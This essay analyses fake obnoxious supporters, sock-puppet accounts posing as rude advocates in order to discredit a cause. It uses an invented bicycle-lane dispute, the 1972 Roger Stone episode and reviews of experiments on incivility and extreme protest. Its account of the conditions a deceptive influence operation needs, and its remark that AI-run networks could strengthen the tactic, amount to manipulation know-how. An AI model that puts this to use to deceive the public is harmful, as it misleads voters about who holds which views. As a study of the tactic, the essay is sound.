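# Fake obnoxious supporters as a way to discredit ideas

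## What the tactic is and what it needs in order to work

A fake supporter is an account, persona or video that poses as a supporter of a position to make that position look bad. Suppose a town council wants to turn one lane of the high street into a bicycle lane. A shopkeeper who opposes the plan opens a social media account under an invented name, fills the profile with pictures of bicycles and posts in favour of the lane. His posts call drivers fat and lazy. When a woman writes that she drives her disabled father to the clinic on that street, he replies that her father should have thought about that before he moved there. He never argues against the plan. He wants undecided neighbours to read the posts, conclude that cycling campaigners are horrible people, and oppose the lane.

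Such an account is usually called a straw man sock puppet online. A sock puppet is an account that someone runs under a false identity. A straw man is a weak version of an opponent's argument that a debater presents because it is easy to refute. Listeners know to discount what a debater says about an opponent, but they see no reason to discount a sock puppet's weak argument, because it seems to come from the other side. Some operators rely on stupid arguments and others on incivility, meaning insults, name-calling, threats or open contempt in public discussion. Both methods are false flags, meaning acts that someone carries out so that another group gets the blame. The fake feminist and antifascist accounts of the 2010s are examples.

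### Neighbouring tactics

Astroturfing can look much the same from outside, but it has the opposite aim. An astroturfer fakes grassroots support to help a position, as a bicycle manufacturer would if it invented fifty polite residents who wanted the lane. The difference matters when someone discovers fake accounts on one side of a dispute, because the obvious guess is that the side they praise made them. In the shopkeeper's case, anyone who guessed that would blame the people he was trying to hurt.

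A concern troll also poses as a friend of the cause, but he addresses its members, whereas the fake supporter performs for outsiders. He joins the cycling campaign's forum, says he supports the lane, and then asks in a reasonable tone whether this is the right year to press for it, hoping to weaken the campaign from inside. An agent provocateur joins a real group and urges its members to do something ugly or illegal. If he succeeds, real cyclists slash tyres, and onlookers are wrong only about whose idea it was, so exposing him does not fully clear the group.

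Open parody differs because the parodist wants the audience to get the joke. Since November 2022, X's rules have required parody accounts to label themselves as parody. But a screenshot of a parody post can circulate without the label, and a reader who thinks the post is sincere is in the same position as the shopkeeper's neighbours.

Sincere extremists believe in the lane and are horrible about it, but they deceive nobody. If they reduce support for the lane, the result is advocate backfire, a loss of support for a position caused by its own advocates. (This differs from the "backfire effect" in research on misinformation, in which people cling harder to a false belief after reading a factual correction.) Studies of sincere extremists are relevant to fake supporters because the fakes imitate them. If real hostile advocates don't reduce support for their own side, the shopkeeper's tactic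 probably won't work either.

These people differ mostly in their intentions, which nobody can reliably tell from a post. Platforms police this kind of deception as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, their term for groups of accounts that work together while misleading people about who runs them. The term covers both astroturfing networks and networks of fake supporters, but not the shopkeeper, who works alone. Overdorf and Schwartz (2020), in *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*, criticised Facebook's version of the concept for obscuring the role of intention, and they knew of no reliable indicator of intention that a platform could measure. They borrow an example from Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game*, in which two siblings pose as political bloggers, a militarist called Demosthenes and an advocate of peace called Locke. The siblings keep Demosthenes going so that Locke will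 gradually seem more persuasive. A reader who came across only Demosthenes would take him for a sincere warmonger.

To show that an account is a fake supporter, an investigator needs evidence from outside its posts, such as a confession, payment records, or technical data tying the account to an opponent. Some of this evidence becomes public in takedown reports, in which a platform or AI company describes an influence operation it has removed or banned. Operators who were never caught leave no such record, so the documented cases probably overrepresent careless and boastful operators.

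### The five-step chain

For the shopkeeper to get what he wants, five things have to happen.

1. The people he wants to influence see the posts.
2. They believe that a real supporter of the lane wrote them.
3. They take the writer as typical of the lane's supporters, and not as one crank.
4. They hold the behaviour against the lane as well as against the writer.
5. The support that the lane loses this way exceeds whatever it gains from the affair.

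*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparable chain for influence operations, which it defines as covert or deceptive efforts to influence the opinions of a target audience. A propagandist who wants to use a language model needs the model to exist, access to it, a way to spread the text, and an effect on the people who read it. The first three stages concern production and delivery, and only the last, "belief formation", concerns the reader's mind. A fake supporter faces most of the difficulty in that last stage. An ordinary propagandist wants readers to agree with the post, but the shopkeeper needs them to believe that a cyclist wrote it and then to turn against what the cyclist wants.

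Steps 2 to 4 each apply only to the people who remain from the step before, so even moderate rates at each step can combine into a small effect. Suppose that in a town of 10,000 adults, to use invented figures, 20% see the posts, 70% of those believe they are genuine, half of the believers think the writer is typical, and 30% of that remainder turn against the lane. The shopkeeper has then turned 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of the town, or 210 people, against the lane.

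The person running the fake accounts also can't easily raise all the rates together. More outrageous posts probably travel further, but they also look more like a hoax or the work of a crank. Extra accounts would make the behavior seem more typical, since people are more likely to see a pattern in fifty rude cyclists than in one. AI-run networks could therefore make the tactic more effective.

The people whom the affair wins over to the lane have to be subtracted from the 210. Residents who had never heard of the plan may learn of it through the quarrel, and some of them will like it. The posts may also make the ordinary campaigners, with their petitions and accident statistics, look reasonable by comparison. Scholars of social movements call this sort of thing a radical flank effect, meaning the effect of a movement's extreme wing on support for its moderate wing. It can be positive or negative,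 and the shopkeeper is betting on negative. If publicity brings 150 residents round to the lane, his net gain shrinks to 60 people. Somebody may also catch him. If the local paper exposes him and another 100 people side with the campaign out of disgust, the plan comes out ahead by 40 people.

Exposing a fake supporter may not repair the damage. Overdorf and Schwartz imagine an audience watching two accounts debate, and a sleuth who works out from the writing style that one person runs both. The audience doesn't care, because it thinks the content of the debate is what matters. This is a thought experiment rather than a finding, but it is a fair warning. The people who saw the insults may also never see the correction.

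Hardly any single piece of evidence covers the whole chain, so each has to be judged by the steps it tests. A view count in a takedown report is evidence only of whether people saw the fakes. A hoax that newspapers reported as real is good evidence that people saw it and believed it, but no evidence that anyone changed their mind about a policy. When a researcher shows people a rude message and tells them that a campaigner wrote it, the study skips those first two steps and can test whether the rudeness makes people think less of the cause. Its result is closer to an upper limit on the effect one such message would have outside the study, where many people would scroll past it or suspect it was fake.

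### A precedent from 1972

The tactic is older than the internet. During the New Hampshire primary of 1972, Richard Nixon's re-election committee tried it on Pete McCloskey, a Republican congressman who was challenging Nixon over the Vietnam War. According to the transcript in WPA Film Library's *Senate Select Committee on Presidential Campaign Activities, June 12, 1973*, Bart Porter, who ran scheduling for the re-election committee, told the Senate Watergate committee that he paid Roger Stone, then a student, $200 to go to New Hampshire and make a cash contribution to McCloskey's campaign. Porter said the order came from his superior, Jeb Magruder. His testimony does not name the supposed donor, but FBI documents released with Property of the People's *FBI Documents on Roger Stone Reveal Sabotage, Espionage* do, although the group's own summary mistakenly has the money going to Democrats.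 According to the FBI file, which The Daily Beast's *The Despicable History of Roger Stone* quotes at length, Porter first wanted Stone to pose as a member of the Gay Liberation Movement. Stone refused and proposed the Young Socialist Alliance instead. He handed over $125 in small notes and coins, took a receipt, and drafted a letter to the conservative *Manchester Union Leader* in the voice of an Amherst student who was appalled that McCloskey would take such a gift. The historian Timothy Naftali, quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, puts the sum at $135 and writes that Stone admitted the fake to Congress. Stone did not have to be rude to anyone, because the Alliance's name was meant to discredit McCloskey. The trick apparently failed because voters never saw the story. In CBS13's *Roger Stone's Original 'Dirty Trick' Target Gets The Last Laugh*, McCloskey recalled that the paper's publisher,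 William Loeb, refused to run it.

### How to read the experiments

Researchers use experiments to test whether people hold an advocate's behaviour against the idea. If a researcher simply asked residents whether they had seen the rude posts and whether they wanted the lane, those who had seen the posts might well be less keen, but perhaps only because angry drivers spend more time in the threads where the posts appear. To avoid this problem, the researcher can use random assignment. She recruits 1,000 residents, and a computer randomly picks who reads a rude post and who reads a polite one that makes the same case. This spreads the angry drivers roughly evenly over the two groups, so if the groups' answers differ by more than luck would explain, the posts caused the difference. An experiment that takes place entirely inside a questionnaire is called a survey experiment.

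Comparing a rude post with a polite one shows how much persuasiveness an advocate loses by being rude. It can't show that the rude post did any harm, because the polite post may have persuaded people while the rude one had no effect. To find advocate backfire in the strict sense, the researcher needs a comparison group that reads no advocacy, or a measure of each person's opinion before they read the post.

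The effect size is how big the difference is. If support for the lane averages 54 out of 100 among readers of the polite post and 51 among readers of the rude one, the effect is 3 points. Since studies use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. With a standard deviation of 25, the effect is 3 / 25 = 0.12. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.12 would put the average reader of the rude post at about the 45th percentile of the polite group. That difference is hard to notice in any one person but could still decide a close vote.

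Small effects are also hard to measure precisely. With 500 people in each group, the 95% margin of error on that 3-point difference is about 3.1 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to about twice the observed difference. With 2,000 in each group, the margin falls to about 1.5 points. A finding of "no significant effect" in a small study may only mean that the study had too few people to detect an effect of this size.

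The last thing to check is whether the researcher asked how much people like the writer of the post, what they think of cyclists, or whether the council should build the lane. These answers can change by different amounts. An insulted driver might rate the writer 30 points lower but the lane only one point lower, because he wanted a safer road for his children before he read the post and still does. A worse opinion of cyclists in general falls somewhere between disliking the writer and opposing the lane. It might harden into opposition over the months, but a questionnaire that people fill in once, minutes after reading a single post, cannot show that. The shopkeeper needs support for the lane to fall, because that is what the council is voting on.

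## Experiments on rude speakers: who loses support

An advocate's rudeness can reduce support for the speaker, the speaker's side or the position itself. Neighbours might think less of the rude cyclist, of cyclists in general or of the lane. Most researchers have looked for harm to the speaker, because they wanted to know whether politicians hurt their own careers by insulting people. That kind of harm doesn't help the shopkeeper, because his rude cyclist does not exist.

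### Politicians who insult people

In *The Montagu Principle*, the psychologists Frimer and Skitka (2018) tested the common belief that politicians please their most loyal supporters by insulting the other side. The title refers to Mary Wortley Montagu, an eighteenth-century writer who remarked that "civility costs nothing and buys everything". The paper reports two studies of existing records and four experiments with 4,837 participants.

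For one of the record studies, the researchers used software to score how polite members of Congress were in debates between 1996 and 2015, and compared the scores with Gallup's approval ratings. Congress was more popular when its members were more polite. According to Pacific Standard's *Are Trump's Tweets Self-Defeating?*, politeness mattered about as much as the crime rate or the unemployment rate. The researchers also compared Donald Trump's daily approval during his first year as president with the number of insults he posted on Twitter. His approval was lower among liberals and moderates when he posted more insults, and it seemed to dip among conservatives several days later. Neither comparison is strong evidence that rudeness lowers approval. A president having a bad week may insult more people and also lose approval because of whatever made the week bad.

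The experiments are better evidence because they randomly assigned what participants read. In one, which Frimer described to Krebs in *Why Kindness Is a Winning Campaign Tactic*, half the participants read three or four of Trump's most insulting tweets and the other half read civil ones. Diehard opponents, people on the fence and ordinary supporters all approved of him less if they read the insults. Diehard supporters rated him the same either way, though Frimer warned that a study can miss a change if its sample is too small. In another experiment, in which Trump responded to a personal attack, even diehard supporters liked him better when he was civil.

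The speaker's party hardly suffered. Frimer and Skitka also found little change in how people rated the target of the insults or in who they thought had won the exchange. Rudeness hurt the speaker mainly by making him seem colder, and it changed people's view of his honesty less. That may be why the damage was mostly limited to him. An unpleasant manner, unlike dishonesty, gives listeners no reason to doubt a speaker's claims about a policy.

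Feinberg and Frimer later asked whether rudeness wins politicians an audience. Matthew Feinberg explains in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) that they had an AI program score the incivility of tweets by Trump and Joe Biden, then counted each man's new followers the next day. Gaskell, in *Incivility Doesn't Pay Off For Politicians*, puts the number of tweets at over 32,000 for Trump and over 7,000 for Biden. The politicians gained fewer new followers after days when their tweets were ruder. The researchers also showed people either real insulting tweets by members of Congress or polite rewrites of them. People who read the originals were less interested in hearing more from the politician, whether the politician belonged to their own party or the other one, and to the same degree. In a further experiment with an invented speech, name-calling caught people's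 attention, which raised their interest, but it also struck them as immoral, which lowered their interest by more.

A fake supporter wants attention without approval, which is a bad outcome for a politician. Frimer and colleagues (2022) found that members of Congress got more likes and retweets for their uncivil tweets. In *If we don't like polarizing politicians, why do we get them?*, Grossmann (2025) reports a similar pattern from the political scientist Mia Costa: most Americans dislike divisive rhetoric, but it still brings viral tweets, television appearances and donations. So insulting posts may spread well among people who think badly of whoever wrote them. Feinberg and Frimer left open whether the speaker's party suffers too. PsyPost's *Study suggests politicians' incivility on social media tends to backfire* quotes them suggesting that a rude politician might even make polite colleagues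 look better by contrast, which would be a positive radical flank effect.

### A rude host on one's own side

To find out whether a rude speaker reduces support for a position, researchers have to ask people about that position. *How Incivility on Partisan Media (De-)Polarizes the Electorate* (Druckman, Gubitz and colleagues, 2017), a working paper that became a journal article in 2019, did this with 5,031 Americans. Each participant read a text that the researchers presented as a cable news segment. Some read Tucker Carlson of Fox News, which Republicans favour, arguing for the Keystone XL and Dakota Access oil pipelines on economic grounds. Others read Chris Hayes of MSNBC, which Democrats favour, arguing against them on environmental grounds. In the civil version of each segment, the host disagreed with his opponents respectfully. In the rude version, he used words such as "idiotic", "parasitic"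 and "despicable", and the accompanying photo showed him looking outraged.

The researchers then asked about both parties and the pipelines, and converted the answers to a 0-to-1 scale. Partisans who read the rude version of a host from their own side trusted their party 0.04 less than those who read the civil version, felt 0.03 less warmly towards it, and felt 0.04 warmer towards the other party. Their average agreement with their own party's position on the pipelines was as follows:

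| Whose host they read | Civil version | Rude version |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| The other party's | 0.63 | 0.67 |

In the study in the top row, the host's rudeness slightly reduced support for the position, by five points on a 100-point scale. The host's manners explained about 1% of the variation in people's answers, an effect size of roughly 0.2. The result was similar for Democrats and Republicans.

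The top row matters most for a fake supporter, because only people who already lean towards the idea have support to withdraw. Druckman and colleagues expected this reaction because people normally adopt their party's line partly out of loyalty. When someone on their own side breaks the rules of polite conversation, they feel more ambivalent about the party and are less inclined to adopt its line.

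The full table looks less encouraging for the shopkeeper. Among people who read civil hosts, opinion differed by 0.10 depending on which side's host they read. Among people who read rude hosts, the difference was 0.01, so the rudeness seems to have cancelled the persuasion. Druckman and colleagues had no comparison group that read nothing, so nobody knows where opinion would have stood without any segment. If it would have stood at about 0.67 or 0.68, the rude hosts didn't harm their positions but failed to help them.

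Independents, who belong to neither party, are closer to the shopkeeper's undecided neighbours, and they reacted more strongly. A rude Hayes lowered their rating of the Democrats by about 12 points out of 100, and a rude Carlson lowered their rating of the Republicans by about 9. Their ratings of the opposing party barely moved. Druckman and colleagues did not report Independents' opinions of the pipelines, so these results show harm to the speaker's party but not whether support for his position also fell.

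Fame may explain why the parties suffered here when Frimer and Skitka found that they hardly did. People already had an opinion of Trump and could blame him personally. Druckman and colleagues deliberately avoided the networks' best-known hosts, whose reputations might have affected the results, so their readers may have treated Hayes and Carlson more as representatives of a party. This is only a guess, because the two projects differ in many other ways, but it matters for anonymous accounts, which have no personal reputation.

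People who dislike conflict tended to react more strongly than people who enjoy it, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. Regular viewers of Fox News and MSNBC enjoyed conflict more than non-viewers. If the same is true of people who read long quarrels in comment threads, a fake supporter's insults there mostly reach readers who tend to mind them less.

### Rude arguments that persuade anyway

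Rudeness might also hurt a position by making the arguments for it look worse. *Experimental Tests of the Effect of Incivility during Internet Political Discussion*, a 2017 conference poster by Popan, Coursey and colleagues, reported that both liberals and conservatives judged an online discussion to be much less rational when it was uncivil, even if the people in it offered reasoned arguments. Their 2019 article, *Testing the effects of incivility during internet political discussion*, also covers how participants evaluated the political group they did not belong to. An online discussion is closer to the shopkeeper's setting than a presidential Twitter account is. However, a reader can think a quarrel was irrational and still agree with one of the people in it. According to PsyPost's *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions*, Popan has acknowledged that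 rudeness may persuade in some contexts.

Druckman and colleagues have a little evidence on the other side. Before their main experiment, they asked 88 undergraduates how effective the segments were, and their answers did not differ significantly between the rude and civil versions. But only 17 to 32 students read each version, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024), in *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, measured persuasion directly by asking people for their opinion on an issue before and after showing them a civil or rude message about it. This let them distinguish a message that fails to persuade from one that drives people away. In Switzerland, 1,340 people read an online forum in which politicians and citizens discussed one of three questions about sex and gender, such as whether to use transgender people's preferred pronouns. The civil and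 rude versions differed only in their opening sentences, which were either "I understand that people might have different views" or something like "this is insane!!!" Overall, rudeness made no significant difference to how much people changed their opinions. Among those who already agreed with the argument, the rude version was slightly less persuasive, with an effect size of 0.12, which is near the limit of what a study this large can distinguish from chance.

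These readers were also unusually attentive, because the researchers had excluded 1,394 people, almost half of those who took part, for failing an attention check. Someone scrolling through a real forum might notice the swearing and miss the argument.

The researchers then ran a similar experiment with 1,845 Americans, having registered their predictions in advance. People read three tweets by John Bauer, an invented independent candidate for Congress, about whether teenagers should need their parents' consent for a gender transition. In the rude version, he swore and dismissed every other opinion as "bullshit". Readers rated the rude tweets as far more uncivil (an effect size of 1.5), but their opinions on parental consent changed almost exactly as much as those of people who read the polite version (an effect size of 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.09 either way). The small negative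 effect from the earlier experiment among people who already agreed did not reappear.

On average, the messages did not backfire by moving people away from Bauer's view either. Across the rude and civil versions combined, 15.7% of the Americans moved towards his view and 10.1% moved away from it. Among the Swiss, 41.4% moved towards it and 26.3% moved away. Some of this movement is noise, because people don't always give the same answer twice on an eleven-point scale. But since the two versions worked about equally well, there is little sign in these figures that rude advocates generally drive people away from what they advocate.

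These results do not fully agree with those of Druckman and colleagues. In the closest comparison, rudeness had an effect of roughly 0.2 among partisans who read their own side's host, and 0.03, with a margin of about 0.13, among Americans who already agreed with Bauer. The gap between the studies is probably real, though chance could account for a good part of it. Bauer was not too mild to produce a similar effect, since by the same measure Druckman's rude segments raised how uncivil people found them by about 0.8, roughly half as much as Bauer's rudeness did.

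The speaker's identity seems a more likely explanation. Hayes and Carlson represented parties that readers belonged to or opposed. Bauer was an unknown independent, so swearing at people discredited only him. If that is right, rudeness discredits a position through the group that holds it, and the effect depends heavily on step 3 of the chain, in which readers take the writer as typical. The shopkeeper's invented man would have to come across as one of the cyclists, not just as a man who wants a bicycle lane.

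The issues differed as well. Druckman and colleagues chose pipelines because few people had firm opinions about them, whereas 74% of the Americans who read Bauer gave the same answer before and after. Being asked the same question twice in one survey may also have encouraged them to stick to their first answer. A bicycle lane that a council has just proposed is more like a pipeline, in that few people have firm opinions about it yet, so opinions may be easier to shift.

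### Readers who react in opposite ways

Even when the average effect is zero, rudeness can move some people in one direction and others in the opposite direction. In the American experiment, the rude Bauer was more persuasive among people with populist attitudes, who roughly saw politics as a struggle between ordinary people and a corrupt elite. He also did better with people who scored low on agreeableness, a trait that includes compassion and trust in others. In Switzerland, populist attitudes made no significant difference. A fake supporter who is rude to everyone may therefore win over some of the readers he was trying to put off.

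Rude comments can also polarise readers. *The "Nasty Effect"* (Anderson et al., 2014) examined what people thought about the risks of nanotechnology after reading blog comments. Uncivil comments polarised their opinions according to how religious they were and whether they already supported the technology. The study is often cited as a warning about the harm that rude strangers do, and it does involve commenters rather than politicians. But if insults made the lane's supporters keener and its opponents more hostile, the town would be angrier and the vote might come out the same, which is not what the shopkeeper needs.

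Loyal followers can even shift their views toward those of a speaker who behaves badly. PsyPost's *Trump's norm-violating tweets erode support for political inclusiveness and equality* describes an experiment with 804 Americans, half of them Republicans who approved of Trump and half Democrats who did not. Each read 20 of his tweets. Tweets that broke political norms made his supporters less committed to political inclusiveness and equality. PsyPost's *Donald Trump's tweets attacking the media, Congress and the courts often backfired* covers a different experiment, in which Miguel Carreras's team had 1,000 Americans read one of Trump's tweets. His attacks on institutions often backfired, but the comparison tweet was itself an insult, aimed at Arnold Schwarzenegger, so the experiment tests his choice of targets more than his manners. Trump's supporters had also chosen him as their leader,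 and people have no such attachment to a stranger online.

People also disagree about what is rude. Vargiu, Nai and Garzia argue in *Incivility Does Not Exist* (published online in October 2025) that incivility is a perception that depends on the situation and the person judging it. They showed 1,884 Americans pairs of invented candidates who insulted or mocked their opponents, and randomly varied details such as the candidates' party and personality and the tone of the campaign. Participants scored each attack from 0 (civil) to 100 (uncivil). They rated attacks by their own party's candidate 2.7 points lower, and attacks by the other party's candidate 3.9 points higher, than attacks by a candidate whose party was unknown.

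That is a fairly small allowance for one's own side. In surveys, Pew Research Center found that Democrats and Republicans overwhelmingly think it very important for the other party's officials to be respectful, but are much less demanding of their own. When people read actual insults, they seem to excuse their own side less than those answers would suggest. This helps a fake supporter, because real supporters who see his posts will probably recognize that he is being rude and not mistake it for plain speaking.

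When a news report described the campaign as full of insults, people in Vargiu, Nai and Garzia's experiment scored a candidate's attack 3.6 points higher for incivility and rated the candidate 4.9 points lower out of 100. The researchers had expected people to get used to insults and find the attack less rude. If readers of ordinary comment threads behave like the people in the experiment, fifty rude accounts would make each new insult look worse. But the researchers suspect that the news report may simply have put rudeness into people's minds just before they judged the attack. Every candidate in the experiment was rude, so the results cannot show how much a candidate would have gained by being polite.

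### Damage to politics in general

Rude arguments can reduce trust in politics generally, as well as support for a particular side. *The New Videomalaise* (Mutz and Reeves, 2005) reports three laboratory experiments with televised political arguments. Watching politicians be rude to each other reduced people's trust in politics, but disagreement alone did not. *The Effects of Political Incivility on Political Trust and Political Participation* (Van't Riet and Van Stekelenburg, 2022) combined the results of 35 studies and found an average effect of incivility on political trust of −0.19 (95% confidence interval −0.30 to −0.09). The effect was stronger for video than for other media, and in the United States than in Europe.

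They also found some signs of publication bias, where studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that find none, so the true effect may be smaller. Even so, this estimate rests on much more evidence than any single experiment. It concerns trust in politics, but people could easily mistake it for proof that rude advocates damage their causes. A resident who reads the shopkeeper's posts and decides that everyone in local politics is awful has no more reason to vote against the lane than for it.

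### From named politicians to anonymous strangers

Frimer and Skitka (2020), in *Americans hold their political leaders to a higher discursive standard*, found that partisans expect better manners from their party's leaders than from its ordinary members, so a rude supporter is probably penalized less than a rude senator. Readers may also expect less politeness from anonymous commenters. *The Role of Civility and Anonymity*, an experimental study of how readers judge comments on news stories, cites earlier research that links greater anonymity to more uncivil comments. A reader who knows this from experience may blame the internet for the insult about her disabled father.

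Someone who dislikes Trump can direct the dislike at Trump, but someone who dislikes an anonymous cyclist knows only that he is a cyclist, so she may come to dislike cyclists in general. Research by Levendusky and Malhotra on news coverage of political polarisation gives this some support. When news stories portrayed voters as bitterly divided, readers moderated their own positions on the issues but came to dislike the opposing party more. The researchers think the extreme people in the stories served as "anti-cues", examples of what readers did not want to be. These people were not necessarily rude, but like the cyclist, they were examples of ordinary members of a group.

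None of these researchers compared how much named and anonymous speakers harm the same policy, so it is unclear which tendency is stronger. The Swiss experiment is most like the shopkeeper's case, because ordinary citizens took part in the forum and the researchers asked about the issue itself. The researchers found no overall harm to the position. The strongest evidence that rudeness harmed a position comes from the partisans who read their own side's rude host, and those readers knew which side he was on.

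Suppose the shopkeeper's posts have the same effect as that rude host, lowering support for the lane by five points out of 100 among everyone who sees and believes them. With the invented figures used earlier, 20% of the town's 10,000 adults see the posts and 70% of those believe them, which makes 1,400 people. Average support across the town would fall by 0.2 × 0.7 × 5 = 0.7 points. Using the result for Bauer instead, it would fall by about a fifth of that or not at all. Repeated insults from many accounts might do more, but people in these experiments read a few messages in one sitting, so the experiments didn't measure that.

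Even 0.7 points may overstate the effect of the shopkeeper's fake cyclist, because that figure comes from comparing a rude advocate with a polite one, and the fake cyclist joins the debate without replacing a polite campaigner. If rudeness only cancels the persuasion in a message, adding a rude message leaves support for the lane unchanged. Vargiu, Nai and Valli came closest to testing whether rude messages reduce support by asking for opinions before and after the insults, and they found no loss on average.

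## Experiments on extreme protest: when supporters put people off a cause

Most of the rude speakers in those experiments were politicians or television hosts, whereas the shopkeeper's cyclist poses as an ordinary supporter. Research on protest is closer to the cyclist's case. Researchers show people activists who block roads or damage property, then ask what they think of the activists, the movement and the change it wants. An anonymous account can't block a road, so a fake supporter who only posts insults would probably have less effect than these studies suggest.

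### The activist's dilemma

Matthew Feinberg, one of the psychologists who studied politicians' tweets, once found protesters blocking his path at the University of California, Berkeley. He supported their cause but struggled to sympathise with them afterwards, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. He later ran the six experiments in *The activist's dilemma* (2020) with the sociologist Robb Willer and the doctoral student Chloe Kovacheff. The dilemma is that actions that bring a movement attention also tend to reduce public support for it. In the paper, a protest is extreme if people see it as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, so a nonviolent motorway blockade qualifies.

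The participants were Americans who did paid tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website. Dolan (2020), in *New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, puts their number at 3,399. An earlier working paper, *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, reported three experiments on public reactions to animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Faunalytics' *Extreme And Effective Aren't The Same* explains that in each experiment, people read an article or watched a video about either a moderate or an extreme protest, then said how much they identified with the movement and supported it. The published paper also covers the anti-abortion movement.

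Extreme protest reduced support for the movement in all six experiments. In five of them it also reduced support for the movement's central cause, and these losses hardly depended on people's politics or their earlier views of the issue. According to Dolan, the extreme behaviour included blocked traffic, vandalism and inflammatory rhetoric. Of these, a fake account can produce only the rhetoric.

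In Campus Reform's *Extreme protest tactics likely to backfire*, Feinberg said the most startling result was that people who watched a video of anti-Trump protesters blocking traffic supported Trump more, whatever their own politics. Extreme tactics also reduced support among natural allies. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that liberals supported anti-Trump protesters less after reading that the protesters had stopped carloads of Trump supporters from reaching a campaign event. Conservatives supported anti-abortion activists less if the activists blocked the entrance to a clinic.

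According to the business school's account, extreme protest is unlikely to change minds about a cause that people have long debated in moral terms, such as abortion. That could explain why the abortion experiment was the only one in which the protest did not reduce support for the cause. The same explanation would not apply to a new proposal, such as a bicycle lane.

In a later experiment, reported in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) described an animal rights group to about 1,100 people. Some read that it held peaceful marches and teach-ins. Others read that it blocked traffic, doused meat trucks in blood and entrails, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Average support for the group was 3.94 in the first case and 2.99 in the second, an effect size of about 0.5. The rude television hosts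 had a smaller effect, but on support for a policy, which is harder to shift than support for an activist group.

As with the rude hosts, the extreme protests may have failed to help the cause without actually harming it. James Ozden, a researcher who studies protest movements, raises a different objection in *Feinberg et al., 2020*: everyone in these experiments sees a protest, whereas outside them a peaceful march gets far less coverage than a blocked road. An extreme protest could therefore win more support in total even if it persuades a smaller share of the people who see it. But this works only if the average viewer moves at least slightly towards the cause, because a larger audience would also increase any loss of support.

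Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff surveyed 121 activists chosen from 2,000 applicants. All but seven were at least "somewhat willing" to take extreme action, and they generally thought it would increase popular support. Onlookers have therefore probably met sincere supporters who behave badly, which makes a fake one easier to believe.

### Why observers withdraw

The experiments also suggest why people hold protesters' conduct against the cause. Observers judged the extreme protest immoral, felt less emotional connection to the movement, identified with it less, and then supported it less. Identification means feeling that one belongs with a group or resembles its members, and researchers measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I feel similar to the protesters".

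In the shopkeeper's town, the woman who drives her father to the clinic reads the insult and thinks it cruel. She loses her warmth towards the cyclists and decides she isn't like them. She has learned nothing new about the lane, but her support falls because supporting it now means siding with people she doesn't want to resemble. The same process would explain why sympathisers drop away, since they have some connection to lose. It also fits the partisans who became less supportive of their party's position after reading a rude host from their own side.

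The evidence for these steps is weaker than the evidence for the loss of support. The researchers randomly assigned the protests but only measured the feelings that followed, so someone who had turned against the protesters for another reason might report feeling less like them. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own experiments and cite a study that followed people over time. It found that identification and support influenced each other, with identification having the stronger effect.

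Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested a related explanation in 2018 with 800 people recruited online. Participants read news reports based on the August 2017 confrontations in Charlottesville and Berkeley between white nationalists and antiracist counter-protesters, with some invented details. KTVU's *Violence by protesters can lead to less public support, Stanford sociologist says* reports that when only the antiracists were violent, readers found them less reasonable and often became more supportive of the white nationalists. Violence by the white nationalists did not change the opinion of readers, who already thought them extremely unreasonable, according to Stanford University (2018).

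The fake antifascist accounts of the 2010s, which called for violence, imitated the side with more reputation to lose. An impostor can do little harm to a group the public already despises. The 2018 experiment is weaker evidence about insults, because reading that protesters attacked somebody gives people a much better reason to call them unreasonable than an insult would.

Existing stereotypes can also make activists less persuasive. Nadia Bashir and colleagues published a five-part study of attitudes to feminists and environmentalists in 2013. Truthdig's *If You Still Want to Be an Activist After Reading This* reports that the American and Canadian participants tended to picture such activists as eccentric, militant and unhygienic. According to Faunalytics' *The Ironic Impact of Activists*, these stereotypes made people less willing to associate with activists or adopt the behaviour they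 promoted. In a comparison quoted in Jezebel's *Nobody Likes Feminists or Environmentalists*, a "typical" environmentalist motivated people less than either an "atypical" one or one whose character the researchers left undefined.

This is relevant to whether readers see the writer as typical. Many of the shopkeeper's neighbours will already think cyclists are self-righteous, so a post that fits the stereotype may strike them as both genuine and representative. However, a reader who already believes that cyclists are awful learns little from another awful cyclist, and her opinion of the lane may already reflect that belief. Bashir and colleagues also looked at people's willingness to take up a behaviour, such as a greener habit, which is different from how they would want a council to vote.

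### Moderates who gain from radicals

The evidence so far suggests that fake obnoxious supporters can damage a cause. But people who dislike a movement's extreme wing may warm to its moderates, which is called the positive radical flank effect. Waging Nonviolence (2022) credits the term to the sociologist Herbert Haines, who saw the effect in donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970. Such records can't establish causation. Radicals may turn to drastic methods because a moderate group is already gaining ground, which would make it look as if the radicals had helped.

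Simpson and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing the groups. In the second of their two experiments, with about 1,650 people, everyone first read about a group called Climate Action Today. For some it held peaceful marches, and for others it damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The researchers varied the group's aims separately. It wanted either to phase out fossil fuels for cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, Global Warming Warning, which lobbied governments, circulated petitions and demonstrated peacefully. Average support for this second group, out of 100, was as follows:

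| Aims of the first group | First group peaceful | First group destructive |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Radical | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Support for the moderate group was about 4 points higher when the other group had thrown stones, an effect size of 0.14. The animal rights experiment produced an effect of the same size. In both experiments, the moderate group's methods seemed less radical by contrast, and people identified with it more. Radical aims made no significant difference to support for the moderates. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders trust what a group has done more than what it says it wants. If so, a fake cyclist who only demands that the town ban cars may not make the real campaign look any better.

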